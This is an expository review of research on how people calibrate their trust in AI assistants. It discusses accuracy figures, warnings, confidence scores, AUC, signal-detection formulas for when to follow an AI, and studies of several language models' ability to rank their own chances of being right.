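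The figure would help someone more if they already knew which questions are hard. F trusts routine answers at 100% and hard ones at 80%, which averages 92%. If she took 17 points off both to bring her average down to 75%, she would trust hard answers at 63%, below her cut-off of 70%, and start answering those questions herself. Her score would rise from 75 to 85. Someone who trusted routine answers at 65% and hard ones at 15% would raise their score from 70 to 85 by adding 30 points to both. An accuracy figure can help people use the resolution they already have, but it can't give them any. It doesn't help C, whose average is already 75%.

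The warning "AI can make mistakes" is vaguer. It applies both to an assistant that is right 99% of the time and to one that is right 20% of the time, so B can learn from it that 100% is too high, but not what to believe instead. F would benefit if the warning lowered her trust by 15 points. If it lowered her trust by 35, both her levels would fall below the cut-off, and she would ignore the assistant and get 70.

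A statement that names the kinds of cases where the AI system fails could give A the knowledge that D has, provided A could recognise a hard question.

### Naming the cases that fail

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) tested statements of this kind with 225 people, who picked out fake hotel reviews or classified satellite images or birds. One group worked alone, a second had help from an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate, and a third had the same AI plus notes on 10 of the 30 items. Each note gave the AI's accuracy on that type of item, which was 40% for one of the two types covered and 20% for the other.

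The notes helped most with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the notes removed that disadvantage. In the hotel review task, the notes didn't help people judge the reviews that had them. Participants who were shown notes improved mainly by relying more on the AI for reviews without one, perhaps because they took the absence of a note as reassurance.

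Over all 30 items, people with notes did significantly better than people without an AI in two of the three tasks, but they didn't do significantly better than people who had the AI without notes in any task. With about 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The test was also easier than the one A would face, because the notes appeared beside the relevant items, so participants didn't have to recognise the type themselves.

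The AI got only 22 of these 30 items right (73%), not the stated 90%, because the researchers had deliberately included many items of the types on which it was less accurate. Anyone who believed the 90% figure would have overtrusted the AI by 17 percentage points.

Teaching people about an AI's weak areas in advance has also had mixed results. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), such training raised accuracy by 5.4% on a task where people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time. It had no effect on multiple-choice questions where the AI was 20 points more accurate than people. The paper attributes the lack of effect partly to this gap. A person that far behind the AI probably has few chances to improve on its answers.

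### Warnings about AI in general

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared that generic warning with more detailed ones. Their 500 American participants all looked at the same five conversations in which ChatGPT answered health questions, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness. One group saw only the generic warning below the chat. The other four groups first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models with an example. In some groups the cards focused on health risks, and in some they also explained how the models work.

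The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health lowered it more than general ones, while explaining how the models work made no significant difference. The researchers had also predicted that the cards would make participants more confident about deciding when to use a language model for health information. Confidence was instead slightly lower with the cards (3.85) than with the generic line (3.97), though the difference was not significant. Many participants wrote that people should verify important information, but few wrote what they would verify or how.

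The cards did produce some functional specificity. They weakened people's preference for a chatbot over web search for medical questions and help with managing a condition, but not for companionship.

Among people who saw only the generic line, those who knew least about AI trusted it most, and the cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a correction of overtrust, which is plausible, but they tested knowledge with two questions and didn't measure how often the chatbot was right about health. Without that accuracy figure, nobody can tell whether 3.13 was too high or 2.73 too low. Because every group saw the generic line, the experiment also can't show the effect of that line alone.

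*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured how 400 participants used advice from GPT-4o. They answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then after seeing advice that might be good or bad. One group also saw a standing disclaimer that encouraged them to verify the advice. The disclaimer and two other measures generally reduced overreliance, but they also made people less likely to follow good advice.

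As an exception, the disclaimer made people better at choosing when to follow the advice on the logic questions, though not on the jars. One possible reason is that people can check a logical argument by reading it carefully, but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. If so, a general warning can improve resolution by prompting people to check advice when they have a way to do it. The evidence for this is limited, though, because each person answered only two logic questions.

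### Showing people a model's limitations

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied people without medical training who used an AI that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. The 418 participants, all in the United Kingdom, rated how much they trusted 15 of its predictions and how likely each was to be correct. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw high-confidence examples, a third saw low-confidence examples, and a fourth saw both. A fifth group also saw both and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot.

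Learning about these limitations had a small and inconsistent effect. The fifth group rated individual predictions differently from the group without examples. How well its ratings matched the AI's measured performance also differed, but only on some performance measures. Scores on a general trust questionnaire didn't differ after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants, such as how readily they trusted AI to begin with. The effect may have been small because participants learned that the model was fragile, but not which of the 15 predictions were wrong.

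Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in the size of the gap between people's trust and the AI's performance, while the introduction explained a further 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encounter matter more than what they learn beforehand. But part of this contrast comes from how they measured calibration. Since the AI's performance varied between sets, the gap would have varied even if every participant had given the same ratings. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%.

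The researchers also expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases but found no evidence that it did. They may have missed an improvement, because they couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of calibration over time. The participants also had little to learn from, because they never found out which predictions were right.

### Miscalibrated confidence

Some AI systems report their confidence in each answer, and these scores can be too high or too low on average. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with an AI's answer and confidence score. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, participants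 said whether its confidence seemed too low, about right or too high, and then classified 30 more.

The 126 participants in the first experiment got no help. In the second, the researchers told another 126 participants at the start whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. During practice they also showed which answers were right, and afterwards they gave the AI's overall accuracy.

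| AI's average confidence | Help | Noticed the miscalibration | Trust in its predictions | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (too high) | No | 26% | 5.22 | 70% | 7.2% |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 74% | 4.42 | 46% | 8.0% |
| 60% (too low) | No | 29% | 4.99 | 40% | 6.5% |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 76% | 4.42 | 45% | 7.0% |
| 70% (right) | No | n/a | 5.17 | 57% | 11.9% |
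| 70% (right) | Yes | n/a | 5.01 | 59% | 12.5% |

Without help, only about a quarter of participants noticed that the confidence scores were wrong, and most of the others thought they were about right. With help, about three quarters noticed. They then trusted the overconfident AI less and followed it less often, which reduced misuse but increased disuse. Their accuracy didn't significantly improve.

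Users of the underconfident AI had read that such an AI might report 70% confidence while being right 90% of the time. This is a reason to trust its answers more than its confidence scores suggest, but their trust in its predictions fell. They seem to have treated a fault in how the AI judged itself as a fault in how it judged photographs. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked functional specificity.

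Participants saw both the statement and the right answers or saw neither, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people between the two experiments. Still, telling people that an AI's confidence is unreliable may lower their trust in the AI overall, even when they should rely on it more.

### A few confident errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to find out how much an AI's errors damage users' trust over time. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result.

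One group saw an AI whose confidence was a fairly reliable guide to its accuracy throughout. A second group saw the AI give five confident wrong answers after the tenth question and then return to normal. The second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the first, and was right in 78% of its bets, compared with 89%. After the errors, its earnings grew by 4.0 cents a question, while the first group's grew by 5.2. A third group saw five right answers given with low confidence, which lowered its bets less, but its earnings grew by only 4.2 cents a question.

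A further experiment varied how many confident errors the AI made. One error did not significantly affect people's bets, but three did. After question 40, people who had seen five errors were still betting 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. By then, the five-error group was right in 90% of its bets, almost as often as the no-error group, at 92%. People in the five-error group had nearly recovered their ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but they were still less willing to bet on its answers.

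Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI. But participants were betting on their own judgement, so someone certain that an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents against it. A low bet therefore indicates doubt about how to read the AI rather than a belief that it is unreliable. Some lasting caution was also reasonable, because participants could not know that the confident errors were over.

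Errors in everyday use seem to affect people's trust very differently. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, about false answers from chatbots. Of those who used chatbots, 49% said their trust hadn't changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some lost trust during the survey, when they saw its example of a false answer.

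About 11% consciously varied their trust with the importance of the task. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70–80% when the information had to be correct. It is sensible to check more when more depends on the answer, but the two figures can't both be right as estimates of reliability, because a chatbot doesn't become more accurate when the stakes are lower.

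### Learning to read an AI's confidence

With enough feedback, people can correct for an AI's miscalibration themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, saw which colour the AI picked as having the most dots and its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the confidence scores meant. After each trial, they saw whether they had judged correctly and earned a cent if they had.

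The AI was right half the time for every participant, but its confidence followed one of four patterns. The typical scores in the table are medians calculated from the experiment's settings.

| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Best cut-off | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 50% | 62% | 86% |
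| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 50% | 42% | 69% |

Participants did best by accepting answers above the cut-off with the first three patterns and below it with the reversed pattern. Overconfidence misled them at first. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten.

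Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a model in which c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's own estimate of the chance that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The intercept, b, is baseline trust, which raises or lowers v regardless of the AI's confidence. The slope, w, is sensitivity to that confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's reported confidence at face value, while someone with w = 0 ignores it. Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. A person with these values would give an answer a 65% chance of being right when the AI reported 50% confidence, 89% when it reported 90%, and 29% when it reported 10%.

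After each trial, both parameters change in proportion to how surprising the result was. If g is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, and each α is a learning rate, then:

new b = b + α₁ × (g − v)

new w = w + α₂ × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

Suppose the AI reports 90% confidence and is wrong. The person then has reason to trust the AI less in general, so b falls, and to pay less attention to its confidence, so w falls too. If it reports 10% and is wrong, b falls slightly but w rises, because the low confidence correctly signalled the error. At 50%, the log-odds of the reported confidence are zero, so only b changes.

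Baseline trust moved in the right direction in both cases, falling from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rising from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 with the standard, overconfident and underconfident patterns.

The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of the participants who saw it as non-learners, meaning that they were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% were non-learners with each of the other patterns. The learners ended with an average slope of −2.15, so they had learned to treat high confidence as a bad sign. The non-learners ended at 0.01. They had stopped believing the scores but hadn't worked out that they could reverse them, which left them in much the same position as A.

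Baseline trust corresponds to the general level of trust, and so to calibration on average. It is the part that an accuracy figure or a general warning can change. Sensitivity corresponds to resolution in Lee and See's sense.

The match with other measures of resolution is looser. Anyone with a positive slope ranks answers in the same order as the AI's confidence, so their trust has the same AUC whether w is 0.5 or 3. With the first three patterns, the AI's scores already separated right answers from wrong ones, and participants learned how much to rely on them. Only participants with the reversed pattern had to learn which answers were more likely to be right.

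Practice may also explain some of the increase in sensitivity. The model treats each judgement as a weighted coin toss that comes up "right" with probability v, so a participant who sometimes pressed the wrong key would appear less sensitive to confidence than she was. If practice reduced these errors in later trials, the slope would look steeper.

The experiment also made learning unusually easy. An ideal observer could have used the scores to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time, and participants got feedback on every trial. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if feedback were late or missing.

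### When feedback is rare

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people don't find out whether a chatbot's advice was right. In the most demanding of its four experiments, students answered 30 reasoning questions and then received advice on five of them from a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that the student was very sure of. Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

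| Correct answers | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 67% | 21% |
| Not shown | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference. With feedback, students became much more wary of the chatbot that had been wrong. But students who had seen it be right four times were the most likely to accept an error from it. Their higher trust was reasonable given its record, but didn't help them notice when it was wrong.

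A general warning didn't make up for missing feedback either. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the instructions said that the adviser might not always be correct and that participants should think critically. On the question they had been least sure about, a chatbot that had been wrong four times still persuaded 89% of them, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times. When asked afterwards, participants did rate the first chatbot as wrong more often, so they had noticed some of its errors but still relied on it about as much.

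The researchers chose the opening questions so that each participant had got half of them wrong and the chatbot agreed with her on half. This kept participants from judging the chatbot by whether it agreed with what they knew. Outside the laboratory, people who know a subject well can often judge an adviser this way, so they may learn more than these students did.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies to chatbots, from conversations that users had published or agreed to share. When an answer contained something that could be checked, users asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five such answers, users questioned about 71% of them or more. These highly sceptical conversations were more common in technical help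 than in writing, perhaps because users get feedback automatically when a program doesn't run.

The 28.7% figure leaves out any checking that users did elsewhere and didn't mention. It does include questions such as "Are you sure?", which the same chatbot answers. That is a weak check, like plotting the *Royal Majesty*'s position from its own GPS. Users also rarely had a source to inspect. Only 1.33% of the answers included a web address, although nearly a third appeared to appeal to research, experts or some other authority.

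People presumably also question answers that look doubtful more often than answers that look right. If so, they will miss many convincing errors, and the assistant will seem more reliable than it is. With Li and Steyvers' overconfident AI, participants adjusted their baseline trust more readily after wrong answers than after right ones. Those participants learned of every wrong answer through feedback, but ordinary users may never find out about many of the assistant's errors.

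## How confidence scores help people choose which answers to trust

User A can't recognise a hard question, so an overall accuracy figure doesn't help her. Suppose the assistant showed a confidence score with each answer, 95% for routine questions and 45% for hard ones. If A believed the scores, she would follow the assistant on the routine questions and answer the hard ones herself. She would get 85 right, as D does, without learning what makes a question hard.

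Confidence scores could help D too, because she trusts all the hard answers equally. If the assistant gave higher scores to the 18 hard answers it got right than to the 22 it got wrong, she could use some of the 18 as well.

Confidence scores help people choose which answers to trust only if the scores tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers call this property metacognitive sensitivity and often measure it with AUC. An assistant that was right 75% of the time and showed 75% with every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help a user tell which answers were right.

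Conversely, a system can have perfect sensitivity but terrible calibration. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) imagine a system that is 100% confident in all its right answers and 99% confident in all its wrong ones. A user who knew this pattern would reject every wrong answer, even though taking the scores literally would mean accepting everything.

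### What rescaling can repair

Developers can often correct a finished system's poor calibration by adjusting its confidence scores, using answers they know to be right or wrong. For Servajean and Servajean's imaginary system, they would replace 99% with 0%.

Rescaling of this kind can't improve the ranking, because if a higher old score always becomes a higher new score, every answer keeps its place and the AUC stays the same. If the assistant gave every answer 90%, the best a developer could do by rescaling would be to change all the scores to 75%. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that better sensitivity usually requires changes to a model's design or training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for example, training raised the AUC of several models to about 0.75, including one that started at 0.60.

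Users also need to know what scale a score is on. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people diagnosed radiographs with help from an AI that displayed its "confidence" as a distance from the decision threshold. When the model's estimated probability of being right was 75%, the screen showed 50%. The scores still ranked the cases in the same order, but anyone who read the figure as the chance of being right would have trusted that diagnosis 25 percentage points too little.

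### The switch point

Li and Steyvers, whose later experiment showed people learning to reinterpret scores, used signal detection theory to work out how much sensitivity is worth. They express the AI's confidence as log-odds, L(c) = log(c / (1 − c)), and assume that it follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. The curves have means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation, σ. Sensitivity is the distance between them in standard deviations:

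d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

The function Φ converts standard deviations into a proportion, so it reverses the z used for d-prime. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d of 1, and an AUC of 0.99 to a d of 3.3.

Suppose the AI is right with probability p and the person with probability h. The higher the AI's confidence, the more likely it is to be right, and at some level of confidence its chance equals hers. This is the switch point, c*. She should use her own answer below it and the AI's answer above it:

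L(c*) = (σ / d) × [L(h) − L(p)] + (μ₀ + μ₁) / 2

The last term is the midpoint between the two curves. The first term raises the switch point if the person is more accurate than the AI and lowers it if she is less accurate. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the switch point is the person's own accuracy, which is 70% for A.

Let F₁ be the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point, and F₀ the share of its wrong ones. The person's accuracy with the AI's help is then:

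p × (1 − F₁) + h × [p × F₁ + (1 − p) × F₀]

where F₁ = Φ(r), F₀ = Φ(r + d) and r = [L(h) − L(p)] / d − d / 2

A person's accuracy with an AI assistant comes from the right AI answers she accepts and the questions she answers correctly herself. With an assistant that is 75% accurate, someone who is right 70% of the time on her own would get 75% if the assistant's confidence scores had an AUC of 0.5, about 85% if it were 0.9, and just over 90% if it were 0.99. An assistant that was only 70% accurate but had an AUC of 0.9 would bring her to 83%, making it more useful than a 75% accurate one with uninformative scores. The AUC stops mattering when the person is almost always wrong, because she should then follow the AI whatever its confidence.

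Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people. Participants watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours had the most dots. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their minds. Each participant did this 100 times with one of five AI assistants and was shown the correct answer each time. The predictions in the table come from putting each group's accuracy before advice into the formula.

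| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | Predicted after advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Four of the assistants were equally accurate, yet people's final accuracy ranged from 67% to 78% depending on how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones (its AUC). The fifth assistant was only about as accurate as the people it advised, but its users did as well as any other group, and significantly better than users of the three more accurate assistants with lower AUCs. Its users started out slightly more accurate than some of the other groups, but the gap was too small to explain the difference.

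The model assumes an ideal user who knows her own chance of being right, knows how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy, and always chooses the better option. Li and Steyvers therefore treat its predictions as an upper limit for real people. Their participants came close to that limit, but they received feedback on every trial.

The formula also assumes that the person is equally accurate on the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. This was reasonable in the experiment, because every animation had the same numbers of dots and so no question was much harder than another, but it is less reasonable for most real work.

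### When people and AI struggle with the same cases

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that confidence scores can improve trust without improving decisions. They asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Some also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, expressed as how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

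Without scores, participants chose the AI's prediction about equally often regardless of its confidence. With scores, they chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%. Participants who couldn't see the AI's prediction and had to decide whether to hand the case over to it showed the same pattern. Resolution requires this kind of selective trust, but the scores did not significantly change the accuracy of the final decisions.

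The likely reason is that the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for the participants. Working alone, the participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Participants therefore gained no accuracy by relying on their own judgement when the AI's confidence was low, and they usually already agreed with it when its confidence was high.

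The same thing would happen to D if she got 40% of the hard questions right instead of 70%. If she answered them herself, she would get 57 + 16 = 73 questions right in total, two fewer than if she had followed the assistant on everything. Her trust in the assistant would still be accurate, but her switch point would be too high.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status, the most important attribute, from the AI. This made no clear difference, perhaps because the AI was almost as accurate without it. The experiment also had only nine people in each version, which may have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

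The reason for an AI's uncertainty can indicate whether a person is likely to do better. Someone with more knowledge might do better if the model hasn't learned enough, but a partly random outcome may be hard for anyone to predict. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) compared these two explanations in *More Than Confidence Scores*, a study of 240 people who predicted health insurance costs. People who saw either explanation relied on the AI less than people who saw no uncertainty, but randomness in the data reduced reliance more than gaps in the model's knowledge. This seems backwards, because people are least likely to improve on the AI's prediction when the uncertainty comes from randomness.

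### Adding the person's own chance of being right

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how likely each person was to be right about each case, so that this could be compared with the AI's confidence. They used the same kind of income prediction task as Zhang and colleagues. Each participant first judged a few cases, and the system turned those decisions into rules that the participant could edit. For each new case, the system applied the rules to similar past cases with known answers. If the rules were mostly right on those, the participant was probably good at cases of that kind.

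The researchers tried three ways of using this estimate, and analysed results from 289 people. The AI alone was right 70% of the time.

| What participants got | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's prediction and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The prediction, with both the AI's and the person's estimated chance of being right | 75.8% |
| The prediction at once if the AI was likelier to be right; otherwise only after they had answered | 76.7% |
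| The prediction only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

The AI's confidence alone didn't help. It made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. All three designs that used both estimates did better, but only the one that changed the order of events did clearly better, and the other two differences could be due to chance. The designs helped mainly by making people less likely to accept wrong predictions.

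Showing people an estimate of their own ability has problems. About a quarter of those who saw both numbers said they ignored them, and a similar share doubted that the system could judge them. The method also needs past cases with known answers and a task simple enough to describe in rules.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that in some situations no rational user can make the best decisions, even when the AI's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. They call a user rational if greater confidence, whether the AI's or her own, never makes her less willing to act on a prediction.

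Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers a score of 80% and another 100 a score of 60%, and both scores are accurate. The user doesn't know the subject of the 80% answers, so her first impression doesn't help her tell which of them are right, but the 60% answers are about her own field, where she is a good judge.

| Assistant's score | User's impression | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Looks right | 50 | 40 (80%) |
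| 80% | Looks doubtful | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| 60% | Looks right | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| 60% | Looks doubtful | 50 | 15 (30%) |

Suppose the stakes are high enough that the user should accept an answer unchecked only if it is at least 85% likely to be right. The only answers that qualify are those that look right to her and have a score of 60%. But if she is rational in this sense, she will put more trust in the higher-scored of two answers that look equally right, so she can't accept the 60% answers without also accepting the 80% ones, which fall short of her threshold. She might avoid this mistake by considering which subject she knows, but she will make it if she relies only on the score and her impression.

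Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose that scores should be "human-aligned", meaning that a prediction never becomes less likely to be true as either the AI's confidence or the person's rises. One way to do this is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the answers in her field would get new scores of 90% and 30%, and the rest would stay at 80%. Ordinary rescaling can't do this because it gives all the 60% answers the same new score. The new scores have an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.62 because they include some of what the user knows. However, the system has to find out her impression before it shows her a score.

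The researchers looked for evidence in a dataset of people who judged paintings, sarcasm, incomes and photographs of cities with an AI's help. On average, people moved towards the AI's view as its confidence rose, regardless of how confident they had been at first. People with AI help outperformed the AI only on the city photographs, the task where the AI's confidence scores were best aligned with people's own confidence. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish much, and the researchers said an experiment was needed.

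*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They could then revise the guess after seeing the AI's confidence, which was perfectly calibrated in all three main groups. The researchers biased which cards participants saw to vary how well the AI's confidence aligned with the participants' own. When a participant's first guess was not the best one, people in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it.

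This manipulation also changed how much participants knew. In the worst-aligned group, the visible cards leaned towards the AI's estimate, so participants had less information to add. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because it saw cards with the same bias, but its scores were adjusted to fit people's confidence. This group made the best guess about 2 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. The researchers expect finer adjustments to produce a larger improvement.

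### How well models' scores separate right from wrong

Some recent models are much better at ranking their chances of success than at estimating them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to forecast its chance for each. The forecasts for the 87 conjectures left after exclusions averaged 61.7%, but the model resolved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

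The AUC was 0.71, so the forecasts were informative. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide what to try first, but not whether an attempt was likely to succeed. Dividing every forecast by six would bring the average down to the true rate without changing the order. The AUC is a rough estimate, though, because it is based on nine successes, some with closely related proofs. The forecasts also came before the attempts, and a model may judge a finished answer more or less accurately than a future one.

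Other tests give very different results. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.92 for GPT-5 on 108 medical questions, but only 0.64 for the smaller GPT-5 nano. The older GPT-4.1 nano got 0.87, so newer models aren't always better at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. The test couldn't produce an AUC for GPT-5.5, apparently because the questions were too easy. Calculating an AUC requires both right and wrong answers, and stronger models give fewer wrong ones.

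In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested leading models from six companies on questions about financial documents. The models answered 68% to 81% of the questions correctly when the evidence was buried among irrelevant files. Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, and argues that people who have to sign off on an answer should check its sources rather than rely on that confidence.

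In a separate chart-reading test by Sánchez, average confidence matched accuracy more closely for some models than for others. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98% confidence and got 97% of answers right. Claude Fable 5 also got 97% right but averaged only 89% confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 98% confidence and got 84% right. A user who read all three models' scores the same way would trust Gemini too much and Fable too little.

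ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, got 0.105. Brier scores reward accuracy as well as good confidence, and Gemini was right 82.7% of the time to the volunteer's 70.5%. If each had stated their average accuracy on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. The volunteer's confidence therefore improved on that baseline by 0.103 and Gemini's by only 0.040. Part of the reason may be that the volunteer found some kinds of question much harder than others, which makes errors easier to anticipate.

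AUC has a similar problem when used to compare models. Servajean and Servajean point out that a model which is better at a task also has more information for judging its answers, so a higher AUC may reflect only greater skill. They prefer meta-d′, the d-prime that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual d-prime shows how much of the available information the model uses in its ratings. In three language tasks, such as detecting whether a sentence was missing a "the", the ratio was above 0.5 but below 1 for GPT-5 and two other models. Their confidence ratings were informative, but could have been more informative even with the same answers.

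This ratio is useful to developers, but AUC is more useful to a user deciding which answers to trust, because she needs to know how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, not why. She also can't assume that the most accurate model has the most informative scores. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), the least accurate model tested had the most informative confidence.

The way a model is asked for its confidence also matters. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five older models on questions about tables, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence was much better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.81. When the model instead judged in a second step whether its answer was true, the AUC fell to 0.51. An AUC therefore applies only to a particular model, task and way of obtaining the score,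 and a company that changes any of these has to measure it again.

### Acting on the scores

People seem to act on an AI's confidence whether or not it is informative. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, note that high confidence can raise trust even when the AI is inaccurate. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, measured the consequences with 184 people who solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI answered half of the puzzles correctly and labelled its confidence as high, medium or low.

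In a study by Fregosi and colleagues, people solved puzzles with help from an AI that labelled its answers as high or low confidence. On eight puzzles, the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and people's accuracy rose by 20 points. On seven others the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The researchers describe the first set as well calibrated, but its distinguishing feature is that the labels separate right answers from wrong ones. Everyone saw both sets, so the labels were almost useless overall as a guide to which answers were right, but people followed them anyway. The two sets contained different puzzles, which may account for some of the gap in accuracy gains.

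Experts can have the same problem. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a study in which five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. In some cases the model was wrong but its uncertainty was low. The paper concludes that scores alone aren't enough to prevent overconfidence in the model, but in those cases the score was misleading, so the experts would have had to ignore it to do better. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty had mixed effects, and five people are too few to show how clinicians in general would respond.

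Confidence scores become harder to use when they come from several systems. Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026) ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents, built mostly on models from 2024 and early 2025. On some questions, teams answered first and then saw answers from two agents, with confidence scores and explanations. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One agent wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

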